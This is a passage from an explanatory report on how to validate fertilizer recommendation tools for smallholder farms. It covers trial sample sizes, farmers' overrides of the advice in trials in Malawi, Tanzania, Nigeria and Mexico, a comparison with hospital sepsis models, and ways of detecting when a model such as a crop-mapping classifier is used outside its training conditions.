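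The choice of farms matters as much as the layout of the plots. Researchers should select villages at random, then fields within them, so that any farmer the tool is meant for could be included. Existing African trials fall far short of this. Nziguheba and colleagues scored how well their trial sites represented cropland in sub-Saharan Africa, on a scale where randomly chosen sites would score 63%. The cereal sites scored 51%. The legume sites scored 35%, largely because one soybean project in Nigeria supplied more than half of the legume fields. They attribute the clustering of trials to logistics and call for systematic sampling of a predefined target area.

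The trial should also cover more than one season. Roobroeck and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and understanding non-responsiveness of maize and soybean to fertilizer applications*, reported the share of maize fields where fertilizer raised yields by less than 0.5 tonnes per hectare. In Nigeria, the share was 44% in one season and 68% in the other, and in Kenya it was 9% and 22%. Plot noise accounts for some of the weak responses but is unlikely to explain such large changes between seasons.

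### How many fields a trial needs

Nziguheba and colleagues put plot noise in cereals at 697 kg/ha, the average from four earlier studies. With that much noise, the difference between two plots has a standard deviation of about 986 kg/ha (√2 × 697).

Suppose the tool's rate really yields 200 kg/ha more than local practice. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a gain, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of fields they need is then

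n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 986² / 200² ≈ 190

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. This calculation assumes the true gain is the same on every field. If the gain varies with a standard deviation of 500 kg/ha, the variance of the measured differences is 986² + 500², and the trial needs about 240 fields.

| True average gain (kg/ha) | Fields needed, plot noise only | Fields needed if the true gain also varies |
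|---|---|---|
| 100 | 760 | 960 |
| 200 | 190 | 240 |
| 400 | 48 | 60 |
| 700 | 16 | 20 |

A trial can therefore confirm with relatively few fields that a tool corrects a large error in local practice. Confirming that a tool improves on a good blanket rate takes far more fields. In an earlier example, a model with a typical error of 30 kg/ha earned $14 per hectare more than the average rate. At $0.25 per kilogram of grain, the noise in the difference between two plots is about $246 per hectare, so detecting a gain of $14 would take about 2,400 fields.

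The required number of fields depends on the square of the plot noise. The cereal trials that Nziguheba and colleagues analyzed probably had plot noise below 697 kg/ha. If the noise were 450 kg/ha, 80 fields would be enough to detect a gain of 200 kg/ha. Researchers can reduce noise by using larger plots and harvesting them carefully.

Growing each treatment twice on every field halves the number of fields needed to 95 if plot noise is the only source of variation, but the trial still needs 380 plots. If the true gain also varies between fields, the trial needs about 145 fields and 580 plots, compared with 480 plots when each treatment has one plot per field. Adding fields is therefore usually better than repeating treatments. Nziguheba and colleagues still suggest a few duplicate plots in each study region, so that researchers can measure the noise instead of using a figure from elsewhere.

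Researchers can also use the noise figure to correct a model's score, because noise makes the model look less accurate than it is. Suppose the predictions typically differ from the measured responses by 1,100 kg/ha. Subtracting the noise variance gives 1,100² − 986², and the square root of that is about 490 kg/ha, which is the typical error in predicting the true response. Researchers need a good local estimate of the noise for this correction, since a small error in the estimate changes the result a lot.

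### Why most villages can't validate a tool alone

Suppose a village runs the paired trial on 20 fields, and the tool's true gain is 200 kg/ha. The standard error of the average difference is 986 / √20 ≈ 220 kg/ha, so the village has about a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant gain and an 18% chance of measuring a loss. If 50 such villages each ran the trial and dropped the tool after measuring a loss, about nine would give up advice that works.

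Requiring every village to validate the tool separately would therefore lead to many wrong decisions. A network that pools the 50 trials has 1,000 fields and a standard error of about 31 kg/ha for the overall average. It can also compare types of field. If half the fields are acid, it has an 80% chance of detecting a 175 kg/ha difference in the tool's gain between acid fields and the others. This comparison can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall average.

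Each village can still learn something from its own trial through partial pooling. Suppose the network's average gain is 200 kg/ha and the true gains of villages vary around it with a standard deviation of 150. The weight on a village's own result is then 150² / (150² + 220²) ≈ 0.32. For a village that measured a loss of 100 kg/ha, the best estimate is

200 + 0.32 × (−100 − 200) ≈ 104 kg/ha

The village should probably keep using the tool and test it again. Analysts can estimate the spread of 150 from the network's data by checking how much more results vary between villages than plot noise would explain. Testing 100 fields in each of two seasons is better than testing 200 in one, because a second season helps show whether a village's poor result lasts.

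### On-farm precision experiments

On large mechanized farms, a single field can provide much more data. The spreader follows a digital map that assigns different rates to plots at random, and the combine harvester records the yield as it goes. The farmer works the field almost as usual. Agronomists call this an on-farm precision experiment.

Researchers ran 20 such experiments on wheat and barley in Argentina, each with six nitrogen rates. They fitted a random forest and a generalized additive model, which adds up a smooth curve for each site condition. The random forest predicted yield more accurately, but its recommendations averaged 20 kg/ha of nitrogen, compared with 44 kg/ha for the additive model.

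To see which advice was more plausible, the researchers divided the larger fields into blocks of a few hectares, fitted a simple response curve to the yields in each block and calculated the most profitable nitrogen rate. These local rates averaged 47 kg/ha. The random forest's rates were 29 kg/ha lower on average, so anyone who chose that model for its yield predictions would probably have applied too little nitrogen. The local rates are uncertain estimates, and the researchers don't consider the comparison a formal test.

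A thousand yield readings from one field in one season share the same weather and the same farmer, so they are weak evidence of how a tool would do on other farms. The experiments also cost the farmer money, since some plots get far too little fertilizer and others far too much. On one of the Montana farms, the researchers and the farmer agreed on a lowest rate of 56 kg/ha in 2021, although the researchers would have preferred to include plots with no fertilizer.

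### Staged rollout

An agency can also use the rollout as a test. Suppose it plans to bring a tool to 90 villages over three years and chooses their order at random. In the first year, 30 villages get the tool and the other 60 serve as a comparison. If the first 30 do worse, the agency can stop before the tool reaches the rest.

This design measures the effect of the advice as farmers actually follow it, which a trial with paired plots does not. But villages differ from each other more than two plots in a field do, so the estimate is less precise. In the Nigerian trial of RiceAdvice, the comparison of 30 villages had a standard error of about 125 kg/ha. With similar variation between villages, detecting a gain of 200 kg/ha would take about 90 villages, split in a similar way between the tool and the comparison. An agency with fewer villages could combine its results with those of other regions,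 or first run paired plots in the villages that get the tool early.

### How hospitals test a shared model

Hospitals face a similar problem when many buy the same prediction model. Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospitalizations. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model reached 0.63, substantially less than Epic had reported.

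Part of the difference came from the choice of outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and the researchers did not. Hospitals also differed, and according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of the model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

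Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that such variation is to be expected, because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly. The hospital would first test the model on its own past records, then run it in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. The hospital could use data from the silent phase to adjust the model to its own patients.

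Hospitals can adjust the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment.

| Health system | AUC | Score above which the model catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters that were sepsis |
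|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version of Epic's model beat the old one at all four hospitals. Local adjustment may have helped, but Epic also changed the type of model, and nobody tested the new version without the adjustment. Even after adjustment, scores are not interchangeable between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Similarly, a farming tool could rank fields correctly but recommend too much nitrogen for all of them.

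Some medical researchers want local tests as well as external validation. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the place where it was developed. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the tests to the planned use. For a model that only one hospital will use, tests on local records and a silent phase may be enough before a trial in live care. A model for many hospitals also needs testing across institutions. Combining local tests with external validation suits farming better than local tests alone, since a village has too few fields to provide enough evidence on its own.

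Hospitals can test predictions locally because they get outcomes quickly and in large numbers. Michigan had 32,642 encounters in four months, enough to estimate the AUC to within about 0.01. Hospitals also find out whether a patient developed sepsis even if nobody saw the score. A fertilizer tool run silently would recommend rates that no farmer had used, so developers could check it only against trials that applied several rates.

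Hospitals have the same difficulty telling whether the alerts help patients. An alert can change which tests and antibiotics a doctor orders, and Wong, Currey and colleagues identified sepsis partly from those orders. They did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. Just as farmers need a second plot for comparison, hospitals would need to compare similar patients treated with and without the alerts to find out.

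## What happens when farmers depart from the advice?

A trial with paired plots tests a recommendation as written, because the researchers make sure one plot gets the advised rate. Ordinary farmers can ignore a recommendation, follow part of it or buy something else, and each of these is an override. Trials in Malawi, Tanzania, Nigeria and Mexico show how common overrides are and how they affect the harvest. The trials provide much less evidence on whether the farmers were wrong to override the advice.

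### The advised policy and the policy carried out

The rate a tool recommends for each field (the advised policy) can differ from the rate farmers apply (the policy carried out), which also depends on their cash, their habits and what the local shop sells.

Suppose the farmers on Fields A and B now use 30 kg/ha of nitrogen. A tool advises 125 kg/ha for Field A and 75 kg/ha for Field B, and the farmers make a fifth of the advised increase.

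| Policy carried out | Rate on Field A (kg/ha) | Rate on Field B (kg/ha) | Average gain ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advised rates | 125 | 75 | 110.50 |
| A fifth of the way to the advised rates | 49 | 39 | 39.78 |
| The same total nitrogen, split equally | 44 | 44 | 35.28 |

A farmer who makes only a fifth of the recommended change still gets 36% of the gain, because the first extra kilograms are worth the most. But only $4.50 of that gain comes from treating the two fields differently.

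A trial of access to advice, such as the staged rollout in the previous section, would measure a gain of $39.78 here. Economists call this the intent-to-treat effect because it includes everyone offered the advice, whether or not they followed it. A ministry needs this figure to decide whether to offer the tool, but an agronomist can't use it to tell whether 125 and 75 are the right rates.

### Malawi: the voucher worked, but farmers bought the usual bundle

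Malawi's government subsidizes the same fertilizer bundle for every eligible household: 50 kg of urea, which supplies nitrogen, and 50 kg of a compound fertilizer with nitrogen, phosphorus and a little potassium. In *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations*, Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) tested whether soil tests could improve on this bundle. They randomly assigned 113 villages, with 18 households in each, to three groups, and took soil from a plot that each farmer chose. Farmers in 40 villages received a recommendation for that plot before planting. Farmers in another 39 villages received the recommendation and a $100 voucher, equal in value to the government subsidy, for any fertilizer at a named shop. Farmers in the remaining 34 villages, the control group, got their soil report only after the harvest.

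| | Control | Advice only | Advice and voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers who said they followed the advice | – | 61% | 93% |
| Urea on the tested plot (kg) | 34.6 | 34.0 | 52.4 |
| Subsidized type of compound fertilizer (kg) | 30.5 | 33.8 | 49.2 |
| Potassium fertilizer (kg) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Lime (kg) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maize harvested from the tested plot (kg) | 779 | 767 | 930 |

The advice alone had no measurable effect on fertilizer use or harvests, although 97% of the farmers said they had received it and most found it easy to understand. The harvest estimate is imprecise, so a gain of up to about 16% is compatible with the data. But a large gain is unlikely because these farmers used almost the same products as the control group.

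The harvest rose by 19% with the voucher. Yield per acre rose by 44%, but the tested plots in this group were smaller on average, and Assefa and colleagues treat 19% as the more cautious figure. The farmers spent the voucher on equal amounts of urea and compound fertilizer, as in the government's bundle. Urea made up half of the typical farmer's mixture whether or not the recommendation included it.

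*Limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations*, the same team's summary from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reports that about two-thirds of households were advised to use potassium fertilizer and about a quarter to use lime. (The paper's table of 1,161 households with usable records implies 78% and 12%.) Only about 2% of the farmers with advice alone followed a recommendation to use potassium fertilizer, and none of those with a voucher did. No farmer in any group applied lime. Voucher farmers applied an average of 68 kg/ha of nitrogen, slightly more than the 61 advised, but only 5 kg/ha of potassium (measured as potash) instead of 59.

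Under 2% of the voucher farmers applied exactly the recommended set of products, even ignoring the amounts. Yet 93% said they had followed the advice. They weren't necessarily lying, since 74% applied at least one recommended product.

Researchers often estimate the effect of following advice by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people who followed it. This works only if receiving the advice made no difference to people who didn't follow it. In Malawi, the extra maize came from fertilizer that farmers already knew. Dividing the 151 kg gain by the 1.7% who followed the advice would instead attribute almost 9 tonnes of extra maize to the recommended products, on plots where the control group harvested 779 kg.

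The trial therefore can't show whether the recommendations were right. Assefa and colleagues suggest that farmers would have gained more by also correcting the phosphorus and potassium shortages and the acidity. That depends on how the crop responds to the products that correct these problems, and too few farmers used them for the trial to measure the response. As in the RiceAdvice trial, no group received the money without the tailored advice, so the trial also can't show directly what the advice added.

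At the farmers' typical selling price, the extra maize was worth 113,250 kwacha, less than the voucher's 170,000. Recipients were still about 190,000 kwacha better off, partly because the voucher replaced fertilizer they would otherwise have bought.

### Tanzania: half the farmers switched products

A similar offer changed what farmers bought in Tanzania. Harou and colleagues (2022), in *The joint effects of information and financing constraints on technology adoption*, gave some farmers a recommendation from a soil test, some a voucher and some both. Only those who received both increased their fertilizer use and yields relative to the control group. IFPRI reports that half of them took up ammonium sulfate, the product recommended based on the soil tests, compared with 4% of those who received only a voucher.

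Farmers in Tanzania had less of a habit to overcome. According to UC Davis, which ran the research program behind the trial, fewer than 1% used any chemical fertilizer on maize at the start. Their vouchers also covered more of the advice. *Relaxing Credit and Information Constraints* (Tamim, Harou and colleagues, 2022) reports that the $40 voucher covered most recommendations for half an acre, whereas only 14% of the Malawian farmers who used their voucher found it enough for everything recommended. And the Tanzanian advice centered on one product, while Malawian farmers might have to replace urea, add potassium and spread lime. The two trials can't separate these explanations.

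The Tanzanian result is also weaker support for tailoring than it looks. UC Davis' *Increasing Maize Yields with Soil Testing and Subsidies in Tanzania* reports that 95% of farmers were advised to use ammonium sulfate after soil tests, while the government's advice for the region left it out. A blanket recommendation that included it would have directed nearly everyone to the same product. Farmers may still have trusted the advice more because it came from a test of their own soil.

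### Nigeria: advice with and without the price risk

Maertens and colleagues compared two versions of advice from Nutrient Expert with Nigeria's blanket rate. They randomly divided 99 villages, with eight households in each, into three equal groups. One group received tailored rates and an estimate of the profit at the current maize price. A second group also received profit estimates for low, middle and high prices, calculated from nine years of market records. The control group received the blanket rate of 120 kg/ha of nitrogen. The table shows the effects after two years of advice.

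| Compared with the blanket advice | Tailored advice | Tailored advice and price range |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers using at least three of four good practices | +22 percentage points | +34 percentage points |
| Nitrogen applied | No detectable change | +11 kg/ha |
| Maize yield | +173 kg/ha | +380 kg/ha |
| Net revenue | No detectable change | +14% |

The yield gain from tailored advice alone is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The increases of up to 18% mentioned earlier came from the group that also received the price range.

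Farmers used more fertilizer when told how much their returns could vary, though the information could have discouraged them. Maertens and colleagues suggest that farmers who know the range are less likely to give up after a disappointing year. But the increase was small. Before the trial, farmers applied about 60 kg/ha of nitrogen, while the tool recommended more than 130 on average.

Much of the yield gain probably came from four good practices: combining manure with mineral fertilizer, splitting the fertilizer into several applications, applying some at sowing, and placing it next to the plants. Nutrient Expert gives this advice to all its users, but the control group didn't receive it. The trial therefore compares a package of advice with a single rate and can't isolate the value of tailoring.

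### Mexico: farmers who could refuse

Corral, Giné and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption*, varied both how specific the advice was and whether farmers could depart from it without losing money. The 678 maize farmers they studied in the state of Tlaxcala already used fertilizer, but typically too much urea and too little potassium. Some received a recommendation for their own plot, and others received one averaged over the surrounding area. Most also received a grant of 2,000 pesos, about $150, to spend at a fertilizer dealer. Some grants paid only for recommended items, while others paid for anything the dealer sold.

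Soils differed more within areas than between them, so plot-level advice could have improved on area-level advice. But it didn't lead more farmers to adopt the recommended practices, and the difference in yield between the two kinds of advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

The comparison is not quite fair because plot-level advice was more expensive to follow. Suppose one field lacks 20 kg of a nutrient and its neighbor has 20 kg too much. Under plot-level advice, the first farmer should buy 20 kg and the second none, while under advice based on their average, neither should buy any. Farmers with plot-level advice had to add about 700 pesos of their own to buy everything recommended, compared with 400 for the others.

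In the first year, farmers with an unrestricted grant took up as many new practices as those with a restricted grant, who would have lost money by refusing. Two years later, the unrestricted group was using 0.78 more new practices than the control group, compared with 0.33 more for the restricted group. They also remembered the advice better and trusted its source more. *Appropriate Technology Use and Autonomy*, a later version of the paper by Corral, Giné and colleagues, also reports that the program reduced fertilizer use without reducing yields.

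In Mexico, farmers with an unrestricted grant closed about 70% of the gap between the potassium they would otherwise have used and the recommended amount. Farmers in Malawi also had money and free choice, but bought no potassium. The Mexican farmers' dealer mixed the recommended blends to order, and farm advisers held meetings and visited the plots. This suggests that the Malawian farmers' refusal had more to do with supply and support than with a general dislike of unfamiliar products, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

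### How long the advice stays in use

In Tanzania, the effect had disappeared three years after the vouchers ended. Tamim and colleagues revisited 920 of the original 1,050 households in 2019 and found similar fertilizer use and yields in every group. Farmers who had received both advice and a voucher were again using as little fertilizer as before. The team concludes that farmers who know fertilizer is profitable still can't afford it. This is plausible, but a severe drought in 2016 may also have left some farmers unsure that fertilizer pays.

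The advice as written was no longer useful to many farmers. The number growing maize on the plot where the team had sampled the soil fell from 822 in 2016 to 416 in 2019. Advice for one plot is of little help to a farmer who has moved the crop to another, whereas a district-wide rule would still apply.

Evidence on other tools is limited. In *Failure to scale in digital agronomy*, Sida, Gameda and colleagues (2023) reviewed trials of site-specific nutrient tools and surveyed developers and researchers. They found little evidence of sustained use, and most tools had failed to spread far beyond pilot projects. The survey relies on the views of people who work with the tools rather than on records of use, but those people have little reason to understate their success. One obstacle Sida and colleagues identify is that the tools account for differences in soil and crops but not in farmers' circumstances.

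### When an override improves the decision

On the imaginary profit curves, an override increases profit if the farmer's rate is closer to the field's optimum than the advised rate. A farmer can improve on the advice even if their own estimates are less accurate than the tool's. If the tool's typical error is 50 kg/ha, the farmer's is 60 kg/ha, and the two errors are independent, the best rate gives a weight of 0.59 to the tool's advice and 0.41 to the farmer's estimate.

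| Rate applied | Typical error (kg/ha) | Average loss ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's advice | 50 | 50.00 |
| The farmer's own estimate | 60 | 72.00 |
| The weighted average of the two | 38 | 29.50 |

Farmers can improve on the advice this way only if they have information that the tool lacks. Past manure use is the best-documented example. *Is soil analysis data of real value for smallholder farmers?* (2019), a conference abstract on trials in Kenya and Tanzania, argues that soil analysis at best confirms what farmers already know: manured fields are much better than others. If past manure replaces 40 kg/ha of fertilizer nitrogen on Field A, the right rate is 85 instead of 125 kg/ha. A farmer who makes this reduction earns $32 more per hectare than one who follows advice that ignores manure. But if the tool has already lowered its advice to 85 to account for manure, a farmer who subtracts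 another 40 loses $32 per hectare.

Farmers may also depart from the advice for good reasons unrelated to the soil. A household without enough labor to spread fertilizer three times may need a different plan. A farmer who borrows at 50% interest for the season pays $1.50 for a kilogram of nitrogen instead of $1, which lowers the optimum on Field A from 125 to 112.5 kg/ha.

Interest alone can't explain very low fertilizer rates. At 30 kg/ha, one more kilogram of nitrogen on Field A would bring $4.80 worth of grain, so interest would have to reach 380% per season for 30 kg/ha to be the best choice. A farmer who applies only 30 kg/ha may have no access to credit, or may fear a drought in which the fertilizer earns nothing. The farmer may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that the field responds less to nitrogen than the tool predicts.

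Harou and Tamim (2024), in *Technology adoption and farmer beliefs*, found that Tanzanian farmers who received soil test results did not revise their opinion of their own soil. But among farmers with a voucher, those who learned that their soil was better were more likely to apply fertilizer. Farmers' stated beliefs may therefore be a poor predictor of how they use information.

### Telling good reasons from habit

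Knowledge, poverty or habit can each lead a farmer to make the same override, so researchers can't identify the cause from a record that a farmer bought urea instead of potassium. They would have to change one possible cause at a time to find out.

| Possible reason for the override | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | The farmer's rate earns more than the advised rate on neighboring plots |
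| Lack of cash | Farmers buy the recommended products when a voucher covers the full cost |
| Fear of a bad season | Farmers follow the advice more closely when they have insurance |
| Lack of supply | Farmers buy the products near shops that researchers have stocked, chosen at random |
| Habit or misperception | Farmers keep the usual mixture despite having money and supply, and earn less on neighboring plots |

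The Malawian trial changed only the amount of money, and not by enough to pay for most of the full recommendations. Farmers bought a uniform mixture, which suggests that they lacked detailed knowledge of individual fields, since that knowledge would have led to different choices on different fields. But they weren't necessarily mistaken, because they may share a correct belief that potassium is rarely profitable in their area. In the legume trials described earlier, potassium added only 15 kg/ha to yields on average, and Schut and Giller found that potassium advice from a single soil sample is very imprecise.

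Calcium ammonium nitrate offers a better test of habit because it supplies nitrogen just as urea does, and the voucher would have paid for it. Among the 97 farmers whose recommendation included it, 25% of those with advice alone applied it, compared with about 10% of those with a voucher. If the shops stocked it, familiarity is the most likely explanation. Assefa and colleagues had no data on stocks, and they propose an experiment that supplies the less common products to randomly chosen dealers.

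Even that experiment would show only why farmers override the advice. To find out whether they are right to do so, researchers would need a paired-plot trial comparing the advised mixture with the farmer's own choice.

### Simple rules as a rival

A less precise rule can do more good if more farmers follow it. Farmers who now use 30 kg/ha on Fields A and B would gain $110.50 per hectare from the tailored rates and $98 from a single rate of 100 kg/ha. If 30% of farmers follow the single rate in full and the others change nothing, the average gain is $29.40 per hectare. Tailored advice would match that if about 27% of farmers followed it, but with 15% the average gain would be only $16.60. Where farmers already use 100 kg/ha, tailored advice does more good because the single rate adds nothing.

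Some simple tools respond to differences between fields. A leaf color chart is a card with strips in several shades of green, which a farmer compares with a rice leaf to judge whether the crop needs nitrogen. Assefa and colleagues cite a trial in Bangladesh in which basic rules for using the chart cut urea use by 8% without reducing yields. They also cite research on a colored measuring spoon that holds the recommended dose, which found that knowledge of the spoon spread between farmers far better than the same recommendation in numbers.

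The Kenyan and Tanzanian conference abstract proposes a compromise between blanket and site-specific advice, a recommendation domain with room for local knowledge. Suppliers would offer a few blends with different nutrient ratios, matched to units on a soil map, and farmers would help adjust the choice to their own fields. This would avoid part of the cost of developing site-specific advice from omission trials, which Maertens and colleagues estimate at at least $1 million for each new region.

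### How overrides bias the data for retraining

Developers may want to retrain a tool on its users' harvests. If they record the advised rate as though the farmer had applied it, the new model will learn the wrong response curve. Suppose a tool has recommended many different rates on fields like Field A, and farmers always apply 60% of the recommendation. Plotted against the recommended rate r, the yield is

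2,000 + 24 × 0.6r − 0.08 × (0.6r)² = 2,000 + 14.4r − 0.0288r²

The optimum on this curve is about 181 kg/ha instead of 125. A farmer who follows the retrained tool exactly loses about $62 per hectare.

Asking farmers whether they followed the advice may not solve the problem. In Malawi, a yes-or-no question would have recorded 93% compliance in the voucher group. A model trained on those records would count many farmers as having used potassium when they had not, and would attribute some of their harvest to it. Recording the amount of each product, and checking it against shop receipts where possible, is much more useful.

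Even accurate records of how much farmers applied can mislead if the farmers had good reasons to override the advice. Suppose two groups of fields look the same in the tool's data, and the tool recommends 125 kg/ha of nitrogen for both. Farmers in the first group follow the advice and harvest 3,750 kg/ha. Farmers in the second group know that their manured fields need 40 kg/ha less, so they apply 85 kg/ha and also harvest 3,750 kg/ha. In the records, the last 40 kg/ha of nitrogen seems to add nothing to the yield. A tool that learned from these records would recommend 85 kg/ha or less to everyone, at a cost of at least $32 per hectare on the fields without manure.

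Developers can avoid this by recording the manure, if they know that it matters. If they don't know, they can vary the advice slightly at random. Suppose the tool recommends 105 kg/ha on a random half of the fields and 145 on the other half, and farmers adjust their rates by half as much as the advice changes. Those without manure then apply 115 or 135 kg/ha, and those with manure apply 75 or 95. Manured fields are about equally common in both halves because the split is random. The average yields are 3,702 and 3,782 kg/ha, a difference of 80 kg of grain for 20 kg of nitrogen. Each extra kilogram of nitrogen therefore produces 4 kg of grain, exactly enough to cover its cost, so the developers can see that the original advice was right on average.

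The variation costs these farmers only $2 per hectare, but the method needs a lot of data. With the plot noise of 697 kg/ha from the previous section, detecting a difference of 80 kg/ha would take about 1,200 fields in each half, and more if the fields also differ in other ways. The method also can't test a product that nobody buys, so if every farmer refuses potassium, the developers have to run their own trials of it.

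## Can a model tell that it is outside the conditions it was trained on?

Trials and harvest records can reveal bad advice only after a season has passed. A warning before the farmer spreads the fertilizer has to come from the model's output or its input data. Many models report a confidence score with each prediction, but these scores can stay high even when the model is mostly wrong. Comparing a new field's conditions with the training data is more reliable, if someone recorded the conditions that matter.

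### Confident errors in the wrong season

In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a public version of Prithvi that maps crops. Its developers had fine-tuned it on about 5,000 US samples. It uses three satellite images from different dates to assign each 30-meter pixel to one of 13 classes, such as maize, soybean or forest. The team ran the model unchanged on 37 places in 12 countries and compared its output with existing regional maps.

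Average accuracy was 0.65 in the United States, 0.55 in South America, 0.46 in Canada and 0.40 in Europe. A score that gives rare and common classes equal weight instead puts Europe second and Canada last. The reference maps also contain errors, but the European map is about 80% accurate, so its errors can explain only part of the drop.

Kolluru and colleagues ran the model twice at eight of the places, with the same year and reference map, to separate the effect of timing from that of place. One run used images from the local growing season, and the other used images from outside it. Each cell in the table gives the growing-season value and then the off-season value.

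| Place | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Dropout entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.00 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.03 → 0.46 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.08 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.11 → 0.30 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
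| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.06 → 0.19 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.19 → 0.42 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class. Calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort pixels into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of pixels classified correctly, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more pixels. At Kearney, confidence almost exactly matched accuracy in the growing season. Off season, average confidence was 76%, but only 36% of pixels were classified correctly. Calibration error rose in seven of the eight pairs.

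In the off-season scenes, the model mislabeled between 12% and 51% of the area with a confidence of at least 0.5. That is a low threshold, but some errors had much higher confidence. At Kearney, the model put 39% of the scene in the class "other" with an average confidence of 0.77, although practically none of that land belonged in that class.

Calibration error can't serve as an early warning because computing it requires the correct labels, but Monte Carlo dropout entropy can be computed without them. Kolluru and colleagues ran the model 20 times on the same images, each time switching off a random tenth of the units in its final part, and averaged the resulting class probabilities. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread across the classes. It is 0 if one class has all the probability, 0.33 if two classes have 90% and 10%, and 0.69 if they have 50% each. Entropy rose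 off season in all eight pairs.

The team therefore recommends replacing confidence scores with measures of this kind. But entropy would make a poor alarm by itself. Off-season entropy at Kearney was lower than growing-season entropy at six of the eight places, so a threshold low enough to catch the failure at Kearney would also have flagged six sets of images taken in the growing season. Users would have to know the normal entropy for each place. Average confidence also fell in all eight pairs, but it has the same problem. A dropout run changed less than 2% of the labels, so the entropy probably comes mostly from the model's ordinary class probabilities and adds little information to them.

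A simpler safeguard would have worked better here. A tool can compare the image dates with a local crop calendar and reject images from the wrong season.

Users can also improve the maps without retraining the model. Within the growing season, average accuracy was 0.49 with images 15 days apart and 0.60 with images 75 days apart. Merging classes that the model often confuses, such as alfalfa and fallow land, raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Merging can't lower accuracy, because confusion between the merged classes no longer counts as an error, but it makes the map less useful to an adviser who needs to know whether a field is alfalfa or fallow.

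Kolluru and colleagues attribute much of the decline in accuracy between continents to poorly timed images. Their test shows that poor timing can lower accuracy as much as distance can, but it does not show how much of the decline timing explains. In Romania, accuracy was only 0.43 even with well-timed images.

### A classifier for trial sites

Instead of relying on the model's output, developers can check whether a new field's recorded conditions resemble those in the training data. Nziguheba and colleagues and van Heerwaarden and colleagues did this for their African fertilizer trials with a classifier that separates trial sites from other places. The procedure has four steps:

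1. Combine the trial sites with randomly chosen locations, ideally an equal number of them on cropland.
2. Look up the soil and climate of every location on digital maps.
3. Train a random forest to predict which locations are trial sites.
4. Apply it to the rest of the map. Each location gets a probability of being a trial site, and a higher probability means it looks more like the places where the trials took place.

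With equal numbers of trial sites and random cropland locations, the classifier should give about 0.5 everywhere if the trials were a random sample of cropland, because it could not tell the two groups apart. Suppose instead that dry areas contain 5% of the trials and 20% of the cropland. The probability p that a dry location in the data is a trial site is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2. The ratio (1 − p)/p is 4, so dry conditions are four times as common on cropland as in the trials.

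Van Heerwaarden and colleagues set their cutoff at 0.53 so that 99% of their own trial sites would pass, and treated only locations above it as represented by the trials. Nziguheba and colleagues used the probabilities to calculate the representativeness scores mentioned earlier. They drew as many locations as the map contains, with replacement, favoring those that resembled trial sites. The score is the share of locations drawn at least once. If all n locations were equally likely to be drawn, the expected share would be 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 63% for a large map. A lower score means that the draws were concentrated in a few kinds of place.

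A low probability doesn't always mean that data are lacking. If the example has 400 trials, 20 of them are in dry areas, which may be enough to make useful predictions there.

### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed measuring the distance to the training data directly. They define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error should hold on average. To find it, a developer takes these steps:

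1. Put all site conditions on a common scale by subtracting the training average and dividing by the training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each condition by its importance in the model, for example how much the error grows when someone shuffles that condition's values.
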